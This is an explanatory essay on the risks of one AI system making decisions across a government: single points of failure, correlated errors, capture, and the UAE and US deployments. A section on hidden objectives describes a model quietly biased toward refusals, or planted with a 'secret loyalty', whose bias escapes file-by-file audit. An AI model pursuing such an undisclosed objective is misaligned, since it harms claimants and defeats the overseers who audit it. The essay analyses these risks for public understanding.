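# One AI system deciding for a whole country: single points of failure, hidden objectives and capture

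## What does it mean for one AI system to decide for a whole country?

Governments use artificial intelligence to help decide who receives benefits, whose tax returns to inspect and which applications to process first. Most of these systems do one job in one office. Centralisation begins when a single system, or one that many offices rely on, does this work across a whole government. This brings three dangers: an error can recur in every decision, a hidden objective can bias decisions unnoticed, and someone can capture the system, meaning they control it and use it for private or factional ends.

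### One claim, one model, three offices

Suppose a country's benefits agency, national audit office and appeals tribunal all use the same AI model. A warehouse worker loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. The agency runs her file through the model, which classifies her work history as too patchy to qualify and drafts a refusal. An official signs it. The audit office later uses the model to check a sample of refusals, including hers. She appeals, and the tribunal's staff use the model to summarise her file and draft a ruling for the judge.

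A model is the trained program that produces an AI system's outputs. The developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough to release. From then on, the weights contain whatever the model has learned, including mistakes. The agency, the audit office and the tribunal are operators, meaning that each runs the model for its own purpose and controls what data the model receives. Each also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every task. The agency might instruct the model to apply the eligibility rules, the audit office to look for departures from them, and the tribunal to weigh the claimant's grounds of appeal. The three systems can therefore look quite different to their users and still run on the same weights.

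A principal is the person or body whose interests an agent serves. The official who signs the refusal serves a minister, who answers to parliament, which answers to voters. The model's principal is less clear. Formally it is the office that runs the model, but the developer shaped the model's behaviour in training before any office wrote a prompt, and anyone who can edit the prompt can redirect the model afterwards. The question matters more if the system is agentic, meaning that it carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions as well as answering questions, because it could then stop the payment itself.

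This case is hypothetical, but governments have built parts of it. Nevada's employment department chose a Google-run tool to process unemployment benefit appeals, for a total of $2.6 million, and Carson Now reported that the rollout was delayed because the tool's accuracy was disappointing. Claimants don't have to consent to its use, according to The Nevada Independent, though officials stress that a human must verify the result. In its own account for NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers, Nevada says that decisions that once took days or weeks are ready for final review in minutes, and that the appeals referees "retain complete decision-making authority". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. The department told reporters that staff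 will always make the decision (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

Those are separate tools in separate countries, each used at one stage of the process. Using AI for oversight is so far mainly a proposal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on US law, suggests that courts and Congress could question AI systems about an agency's decision to get cheap expertise for judging whether the agency acted correctly. This would help overseers who lack specialists, but it would help much less if the agency had made the decision with the same model, because the reviewer would then have the same blind spots.

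### Legal authority, a shared model, a shared platform

The simplest form of centralisation gives one system legal authority, so that its output takes effect as an official decision without any official adopting it. Ordinary public law is an obstacle to this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws on Australian statute, explains that a decision affecting a person's rights must come from the officer who holds the statutory power. An output that no authorised officer adopted "may not be a decision at all", and a court may set it aside. Even Albania, which presented a software avatar named Diella as a minister, issued a decree under which the prime minister takes responsibility for it, as Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. A government that wanted to go further would probably have to change the law in public, where opponents could see the change before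 it took effect.

Legally separate offices can share a model without such a law by buying the same product. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which does much of the US federal government's purchasing, announced that Anthropic would offer its model Claude to the executive, the legislature and the judiciary for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). In October 2026 the GSA and Anthropic replaced that offer with a 40% discount and extended it to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic then counted about 500 government organisations among its users, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

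An agency may be offered a model and never use it, or use it only for tasks that involve no decisions. The examples in Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) include a pilot at the federal personnel office, access for scientists at two national laboratories and help with planning a drive on Mars, none of which resembles refusing a benefit. But the purchases do establish the condition for a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. In the wider market, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections, according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which warns of correlated failures across many companies as a result. Public offices that buy from the same three suppliers face the same risk.

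On a shared platform, the models may differ, but everyone reaches them through the same system. GSA opened USAi in August 2025 for federal agencies to try out and compare AI systems from different developers, and described it as an evaluation suite. It has since begun to charge for the service, which one of its officials called a "shared government platform and landing zone" in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*. USAi isn't used to decide benefit claims, but events in early 2026 showed that one office can change which models all the other agencies can reach through it. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 27 February GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule. A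 federal court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after which GSA (2026) restored the earlier arrangement. The president's directive also applied outside the platform, so removal from USAi was not the only means of cutting off access.

A platform can also be a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. In November 2026 a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions cut off people claiming Universal Credit, pensions and disability benefits all at once. HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, covers the outage as of its fourth day. The department's computer systems had failed, not an AI decision-maker, and everyone could see that they had stopped. A shared model that corrupts decisions would be harder to notice, because the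 website would keep running and the letters would still go out on time.

How many offices depend on an AI system and who controls it are separate questions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) measures "system centralization" by how far executive authorities control or influence a system and how many data sources feed it, and finds that centralised systems leave fewer institutions able to veto or constrain them. A face-recognition network that serves one police force under one minister would score high on executive control. Claude, which is used in hundreds of public bodies but whose developer is in open dispute with the White House, would score lower on executive control, even though more offices depend on it.

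### When the official only signs

In every real case above, officials insist that a human decides. Whether that is true depends on how staff use the system's result. In 2014, Poland's government introduced a scoring system in the job centres of almost 350 towns and cities. The system used 24 data points, such as age, disability and length of unemployment, to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could override the result, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

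A low override rate does not by itself prove that clerks had stopped deciding, but agreement with the system is unlikely to explain it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others staff treated the score as one part of a broader assessment. The law gave all clerks the same authority, but how much of it they used depended on their workload and their managers.

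John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) borrows three categories from the debate over military drones. With a human in the loop, a system acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human command or oversight. Poland's clerks were formally in the loop, yet many of them had become what Danaher calls "mere implementers" of an algorithm's judgments. He adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, which makes it hard for the person in the loop to second-guess them. Complexity was not the obstacle in Poland, where the scoring rules were simple enough to print, as a digital rights group did after a legal fight with the ministry. An official who reviews a fluent draft from a large language model has less information for judging it than those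 clerks had.

The signature on the warehouse worker's refusal settles who is legally responsible, but it is weak evidence of who made the decision. Better evidence would be how long officials spend on each file, how often they depart from the system's recommendation, and what happens to them when they do.

### Singletons and algocracies

Two established terms are close to this subject but don't match it exactly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, it could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself.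 A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals.

A national benefits model is much smaller than a singleton, since it does not rule the world and the government can switch it off. Bostrom's worry about singletons still partly applies. He observes that when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform, whereas none of these correctives works under a bad singleton. A country that hands its decisions to one AI system still has foreign neighbours, so it keeps those correctives. But it may lose the ability to compare one region's office with another's, which might have shown that something was wrong.

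Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data on which people usually base decisions, and so structure and constrain how people interact with one another and with that data. He builds on the work of the sociologist A. Aneesh, in which prices structure and constrain behaviour in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher uses the term neutrally and explicitly excludes the scenario of machines seizing power. He is concerned with whether decisions can be legitimate when people cannot understand them or take part in them.

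Danaher's definition of algocracy does not require a single system. If every town in a country bought a different algorithm from a different firm, the country would still be an algocracy, with the opacity that troubles Danaher, but no single mistake would affect every town. Hassani (2026) blurs this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, arguing that AI, once it becomes the single lens for information and decisions, "necessarily centralises power". That is plausible for one model controlled by one party, but it does not follow for AI as a whole, which consists of many products with different developers and operators.

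### Three things that could go wrong with the claim

The model in the warehouse worker's case might have learned in training to treat a week without a payslip as a week spent not looking for work. People on short contracts have many such weeks. The agency's system would refuse her for that reason, the auditor's system would treat the gaps the same way and pass the refusal, and the tribunal's draft would uphold it. This is correlated error, the tendency of decisions or systems to be wrong in the same cases. Nobody would have intended the error or gained from it. Human caseworkers make mistakes like this too, but they do not all make the same one, and a claimant who met a careless official at the agency had some chance of a careful one on appeal. Sharing a model makes a repeated error more likely but not certain, since a different prompt or new evidence might produce a different answer.

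Even if the model read payslips perfectly, the rules would still allow either answer on many claims. A hidden objective, a goal that shapes a system's decisions without being disclosed to those who rely on it, could decide those claims. Training might have accidentally rewarded low spending, for example, so that the model leans towards refusal whenever a refusal is defensible. An auditor could check any single file and find nothing wrong, because the bias shows only across many close cases. If someone planted the goal to serve a particular principal, it is a secret loyalty and a means of capture.

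Capture can also happen in the open, through an accurate model with no hidden goal. A minister who controls the agency's system prompt could add a line demanding extra documents from claimants in districts that voted for the opposition, and the model would do as instructed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI can shift power between people even when "the technology behaves as its operators intend". It also argues, fairly, that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. For the warehouse worker, much would depend on whether the minister controlled only the agency's prompt or the tribunal's as well.

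These problems need different remedies. Retraining the model on better employment records would fix the misread payslips but leave the minister's instruction in place. Voters could remove the minister, but the model might still lean towards refusal.

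## Why would a government want one system, and how far has any gone?

If a country's only model misread payslips, retraining it once would fix the error in every office, whereas a country whose offices used forty models would have to check all forty for the same fault. Governments have other reasons to prefer one system, and some of them are good.

### What one system could do better

People with the same claim should get the same answer, but human officials often give them different ones. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions in the United States. At the immigration court in Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Clerks assigned cases more or less at random, so one judge is unlikely to have received much weaker cases. Using one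 model with fixed instructions should make decisions on these applicants far more consistent. It would not show which judge had been right, though, and every Colombian applicant at the court might end up with a 5% chance.

One system could also leave fewer officials to bribe. Where hundreds of inspectors can each grant or withhold a permit, an applicant needs to find only one who takes bribes. An applicant can't bribe a model, and its operator can keep a record of every decision and the information behind it. The few people who can change the model, its instructions or its data can still be bribed. They are easier to watch because there are few of them, but a bribe to any one of them can affect many more decisions than a bribe to an inspector.

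Joined-up data is part of the official case in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2026 its Cabinet adopted a "single federal reference model" for designing public services, to replace fragmented approaches, and a policy of collecting data once and sharing it securely between public bodies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* also lists lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services among the aims. Under such a policy the warehouse worker would prove her employment history once, and an agency missing some of her payslips might find those months in her tax records.

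Much of this doesn't require a single decision-maker. Nevada's appeals tool can save its referees time even if no other office uses it, and two agencies can read the same tax record and still decide separately. Centralisation adds speed mainly where one office has to wait for another. In the UAE emirate of Ajman, an AI assistant renews trade licences, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). If the shop's tenancy contract also needs renewing, the assistant first arranges that with the municipality. Even this only requires the two offices' systems to exchange requests. Testing is a better argument for one model, because a government with few AI specialists could test one thoroughly but not forty.

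Nick Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each party does better by not cooperating. Countries in an arms race would be better off if they all stopped, yet none wants to stop alone. A single decision-maker above them could decide that all should stop and enforce the decision. Government departments have smaller versions of this problem. A hospital may discharge patients early to protect its own budget and leave the social care department with a larger bill. A system that decided for both could pick whatever cost least overall. But the argument is weaker within a country than between countries, because a country already has a cabinet and a treasury to settle such disputes and the world has no equivalent. The single decision-maker would also need to know what the doctors and social workers know.

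### Can the centre know enough?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could collect all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just become available. Hayek argued that statistics can't capture this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that matter to the decision. Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why.

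Hayek's point about knowledge still applies to a benefits office, although he was attacking central economic planning and no market price can show whether a claim is genuine. A caseworker in the warehouse worker's town may know that the warehouse lays off half its staff every January and rehires them in March. She would therefore not treat gaps in a work record there as a sign of idleness, whereas a national model given only employment dates might.

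The political scientist James Scott found a similar weakness in large state projects. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony who wanted a reliable yield of timber. They counted only saleable wood, and gradually replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. The first planting grew well on soil that the old forest had enriched, but the next grew much worse. Trees mature slowly, so the mistake became obvious only decades later. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical, local know-how that such schemes leave out.

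He thought some simplification was necessary, since a state needs maps and registers to vaccinate children or relieve a famine. The worst disasters in his account, such as the forced resettlement of millions of Tanzanians into planned villages in the 1970s, combined simplified records with overconfidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A government that adopts one AI system gets the simplified records and perhaps the overconfidence. Whether it can impose the results on people who object depends on its courts, elections and press.

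Defenders of centralised AI have a good reply to part of this. Hayek and Scott were writing about planners who worked from tables and maps, whereas a language model can read a claimant's letter. It could interview every claimant in her own language, ask about missing details, and detect when forty people from one warehouse have given the same explanation. No ministry has had enough staff to do this. If the system works as described, the central government is no longer limited to what it can learn from statistics.

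But the centre may still not learn what it needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and notes that sensing can fail through bias, too little detail or late information. Interviews don't remove these problems. Claimants know that their answers affect their income, so some will slant them, whereas a factory shows that it needs tin by paying more for it. A caseworker may also not realise that a fact matters until a particular file brings it to mind, so she could not have entered it in a database beforehand, and the claimant might not think to mention it.

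The same paper holds that control also takes "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. If the law allows the agency only to grant or refuse, a system with full information about the January layoffs still can't offer a seasonal payment. Local information also can't settle how many wrongful refusals a country should accept to prevent one fraudulent claim, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that.

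The case for one system is strongest for routine transactions with clear rules, such as renewing a passport. It weakens the more a decision depends on local circumstances or on a choice between competing aims. The UAE's government makes a roughly similar distinction in its plans.

### How far the UAE has got

As far as public records show, no single AI system, including Albania's Diella, governs a country. The UAE has announced a much broader programme than Diella. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it.

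The Cabinet approved a framework for carrying out the plan in May. The first phase covers services for citizens, residents and businesses, as well as general public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry has to form a team under its minister to set targets and choose indicators for measuring the change. The government also began a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. More than 50 federal entities are involved, according to The Week's *Human centric AI inside the UAE's strategy for safe government automation* (2026). In October the government opened a lab where ministries develop and test services with the people who use them.

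The Cabinet approved the full strategy on 25 November, seven months after the prime minister announced the target. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists its aims, which include cutting the time that government operations take by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%". The announcement doesn't define accuracy or give a starting point, so the second aim means little.

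Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the first four federal AI agents: a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax auditing agent that helps verify data, a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for service staff, and a technical support agent that manages IT services and assists technicians. By this description, they mostly help employees do their existing jobs, a more modest role than the language of autonomy suggests. None is presented as issuing a tax demand or awarding a contract by itself.

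At the November meeting the Cabinet also approved the launch of FedAI, a common platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents and share finished tools. Its National AI Gateway gives them a single secure point of access to several models. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that ministries will be able to choose between commercial models and open-source models that run on infrastructure under national control, and that the government can add others later. Seventeen companies and organisations joined as the first partners on 27 November, according to Gokulan (2026) in *UAE's next AI leap*.

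Every federal agent must also connect to what Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can continuously audit them. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he says the government examined all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. It has excluded the other 30% for now because a mistake would be too risky. If an agent's decision would affect someone's livelihood, he said, "then it's a red line". The government tolerates more autonomy for low-risk tasks such as some document renewals. Al Olama compared the agents' permissions to those in a bank, where one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. The institution that deploys an agent remains responsible for any harm.

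That is a much narrower promise than half of government acting autonomously, and it leaves the warehouse worker's claim to a human. In practice, it may be hard to separate the work left to humans from the work given to agents. A shopkeeper could lose her income if an agent fails to renew her trade licence, even though a renewal looks like paperwork. The safest version would let an agent approve routine renewals and pass every doubtful case to an official. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether all the UAE's agents will work this way.

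Most of the systems that already complete transactions belong to individual emirates. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, and WAM, the state news agency, reports that AI is involved in processing 95% of its requests. Ajman completed its first trade licence renewal by agentic AI in July 2026. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in less than 90 days. Thirteen of those 16 rely on a framework for reconciling payments, which is a useful task but far from governing. These are the authorities' own figures, and they count the transactions handled but not the errors.

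The UAE's federal system that most people will notice is Mira, an assistant meant to carry out transactions across government through conversation. It will open in stages from March 2027, and officials promise to include all government services before the end of that year. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) lists passport renewals, residence permits for family members and medical appointments as planned uses, and adds that some procedures may still need approval from the user or action by an official. Mira would give people one way to reach many offices, but it would become a single decision-maker only if those offices also handed over their decisions.

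The UAE may well report that it has reached 50%, but outsiders will find that number hard to interpret because ministries will assess for themselves, using technical and operational criteria, whether a system counts as agentic AI. Their leaders are judged on how quickly they adopt it, so they have a reason to classify generously. The number of decisions that took effect without an official reading the file would be a far better measure of how much power has moved to AI.

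The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* objects that such systems still make errors and can amplify bias, and that they will face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom. The control tower partly addresses this by creating a record that can be inspected, but the government runs the tower, and an outside critic would want to check the government's own conduct. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, classed the plan as a hazard at a time when no harm from it had come to light.

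### The United States buys from several suppliers

American agencies have bought AI through more separate deals. In August 2025 the General Services Administration signed agreements for Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini under its OneGov purchasing programme, according to a post by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The month before, the Pentagon had signed contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

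Anthropic, one of the original four, was not among those eight. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, follows the dispute through the courts. In August 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked one of two orders that labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but in September an appeals court upheld the other, so the Pentagon may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Separately, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. An office that had built its work around either model would have needed a substitute for more than two weeks.

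Agencies also use the models in different ways. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026), the National Institutes of Health is building applications for particular jobs, while the State Department runs its own chat tool, which an official estimates saves each user about two hours a week. The Library of Congress tests ideas in a closed environment before committing to them. All three are still working out how to expand such tools, and cost may slow them down. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expects AI use to fall over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts end.

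How likely government offices are to make the same errors depends on which models they choose, and offices that buy separately can still choose the same ones. Dillingham and colleagues observe that offices in every branch of government use the same handful of advanced models for research, bill summaries and first drafts, and that congressional staff largely use the same commercial products as the public. The UAE could in principle do the opposite and connect its ministries through one gateway to models that err in different ways.

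### How concentrated is the supply of models?

The range of suppliers limits how different those choices can be. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are expressed as percentages, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

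Estimates from 2026 differ widely because they measure different things. The most recent, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published in November, counts business relationships between organisations. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates shares of the market for running language models.

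| What the shares measure | Date | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*) | Published November 2026 | About 360 | About 28 |
| Usage on OpenRouter (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 2026 | About 1,150 | About 9 |
| Market for running models (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | About 5 |

The November figure is the newest but probably the least informative about dependence, because it is based on how many relationships a supplier has, not how much money or work passes through them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* says that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. OpenRouter's traffic reflects actual use, and the largest supplier has 19% of it. But the service attracts developers who want to switch between models, so its traffic may make the wider market look more varied than it is.

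The highest estimate gives four companies 81% of the market, with OpenAI alone at 34%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls this "moderately concentrated" because the concentration index is below 2,500, but US authorities set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines. The market is still becoming more competitive. By the same estimate, the index was 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had 65% of the market.

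A government may have fewer options than the market as a whole. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and models from American developers for 33%, but US agencies face restrictions on foreign models. Concentration also depends on the task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, finds from OpenRouter's 2025 data that a few commercial providers dominate some kinds of work, including legal and health-related tasks similar to those of a benefits agency or tribunal. Offices that pick different models may still run them in the same data centres, because three companies hold 63% of the cloud computing market.

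None of these figures is a count of government decisions. A ministry could have contracts with five suppliers and still send nearly all its benefit claims to one of them. To show how the claims were divided, it would have to record which model contributed to each decision and publish the totals. If the UAE's control tower logs what Al Olama says it logs, that count should be fairly easy to make there.

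## Why does an error matter more when one system makes every decision?

Suppose a country decides a million benefit claims a year, each with a 1% chance of being decided wrongly. It can expect 10,000 wrong decisions whether thousands of caseworkers or a single model decides the claims. But with a single model, the actual number can be much further from 10,000.

### The same average, a wider spread

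Let N be the number of decisions, p the probability that any one of them is wrong, and r the correlation between the errors in any two. At r = 0, learning that one decision is wrong gives no information about the next. At r = 1, either every decision is wrong or none is. Then:

expected number wrong = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The variance measures how widely the number of errors spreads around its average. Each decision adds p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of Np(1 − p). Each decision also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds rp(1 − p). With a million decisions, there are so many pairs that even a tiny correlation can add a lot to the variance. The expected number of errors doesn't depend on r.

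The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives a typical distance from the average. For N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01:

| Correlation (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 9,950 |
| 1 | 10,000 | About 99,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the total 100 times larger. Suppose 100 countries each adopt a single model. In 99 of them, the model gets 9,000 claims in a million wrong. In the other, the model has a serious flaw and gets 109,000 wrong. The average is 10,000, and for a government that doesn't know which of the 100 countries it will be, the correlation is 0.01. If caseworkers erred independently, a total of 109,000 would be almost a thousand standard deviations above the average, so it would practically never happen.

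Caseworkers' errors are already correlated because caseworkers attend the same training and follow the same guidance. A badly worded manual can lead all of them to make the same mistake. Moving to one model increases that correlation, but nobody has measured by how much for a benefits system.

A wider spread in the number of errors matters because a wrongful refusal can do more harm when there are many others, since the services that repair errors have limits. A tribunal that can hear 20,000 appeals a year could deal with all 10,000 errors in an ordinary year, but 109,000 errors would leave 89,000 people waiting. However, newspapers are much more likely to report 109,000 wrongful refusals than 10,000 scattered ones, which might continue for decades.

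### One person, five offices

It also matters whether the errors fall on the same people. Suppose someone asks five offices for help, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly refusing her. If the offices err independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share a system that gives them all the same answer, it is 1 in 10. Among a million such people, all five offices would refuse about 10 in the first case and about 100,000 in the second.

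Either way, people are wrongly refused 0.5 times on average. With independent offices, 41% of people are wrongly refused at least once, whereas with a shared system 10% are wrongly refused all five times and the rest never are. Which is better depends on what the offices do. Someone who could borrow from any of five public lenders needs only one to say yes, so she should want them to decide independently. Someone who needs five permits to open a restaurant should prefer the shared system, which gives her a 90% chance of getting them all, compared with 59% from independent offices. The warehouse worker is more like the borrower, because she needs only one of the agency, the audit office and the tribunal to notice the mistake about her payslips.

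Independent offices also give people who don't qualify more chances to be approved. If each of five offices wrongly approves 10% of them, someone who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. With a shared system the chance stays at 10%, so a government worried about fraud has a good reason to want a shared system.

### Do real systems fail the same people?

Most real systems fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure where. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails and divide it by the share that independent failures would produce:

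homogenisation = observed rate of failure by all ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the failure rates of the separate decision-makers. The five independent offices would score 1, and the five that share a system would score 10,000. Without the division, the measure would mostly show that inaccurate systems fail more people.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether systems built from shared parts score higher. In one experiment they used US census data to train models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Using the same records generally raised the score, but error rates hardly differed, so a government that checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. Scores were also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a test for group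 discrimination could overlook a person whom every system fails.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs more often than those built on a shared model called CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept its weights unchanged shared more failures than those that adjusted them. Three offices that use the same model and differ only in their system prompts also leave its weights unchanged, so they may be closer to the group that shared more failures. But the experiment didn't vary prompts, and its models were much smaller than the ones governments buy now.

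Products from competing companies can fail together too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks, which were recognising spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a piece of text is positive. On one set of 2,000 recordings, the speech systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If they had failed independently, all three would have misheard 2.7% of the recordings, but all three actually misheard 12.9%. On a much easier set of 30,000 recordings, independent failures would be expected to produce less than one recording that all three misheard, but there were about 60.

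Some of this happens because certain cases, such as a mumbled word, are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explained only part of the pattern. To explain all of it, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times harder than average. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any such measurement depends on how researchers expect independent systems to behave and on which models and questions they compare. A high score is therefore weak evidence about the cause. The cause makes no difference to someone whom every office refuses, but it matters to a government considering buying a second model, because that model would help little with cases that are hard for everyone.

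Human experts can fail together even more often than AI models. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2% more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5% less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

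### When does a quirk become an injustice?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman ask what is wrong with a bad rule that many decision-makers share. They imagine a manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it doesn't serve her aims, and she will miss good workers. They argue that it still doesn't wrong the applicants she rejects. An employer must not discriminate by race, for example, but she has no duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. Rejected applicants can also apply to another employer with different quirks.

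If every employer uses the same hiring program, an applicant it rejects can't get a second chance from another employer. Programs can pick up arbitrary rules by accident. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to look for the word "PORTABLE", which portable scanners stamped on their images, because patients scanned that way were more often ill. If a hiring program learned a similar rule, it could shut the same people out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman argue that such broad exclusion needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even an accurate rule may not justify it, since higher profits are a poor reason to keep someone out of work altogether.

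Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models with the same overall accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision, so that the same person isn't turned down every time. This can work without finding every bad rule because such models often disagree about particular people, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Jain and Suriyakumar (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, focus on bottlenecks, the decision points people must pass to reach an opportunity. By their standard, ten different models could still be a problem if all ten demanded the same credit score.

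Creel and Hellman write about fields such as hiring and lending, where the law mostly lets decision-makers choose their own criteria. The law sets a benefits agency's criteria, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs a claimant who meets them. She also can't claim unemployment benefit from a competing state. Her second chance is an appeal, which is much less valuable if it relies on the same model. Choosing a model at random would restore some of that value, but two people with identical files might then get different answers, as Colombian asylum seekers did in Miami.

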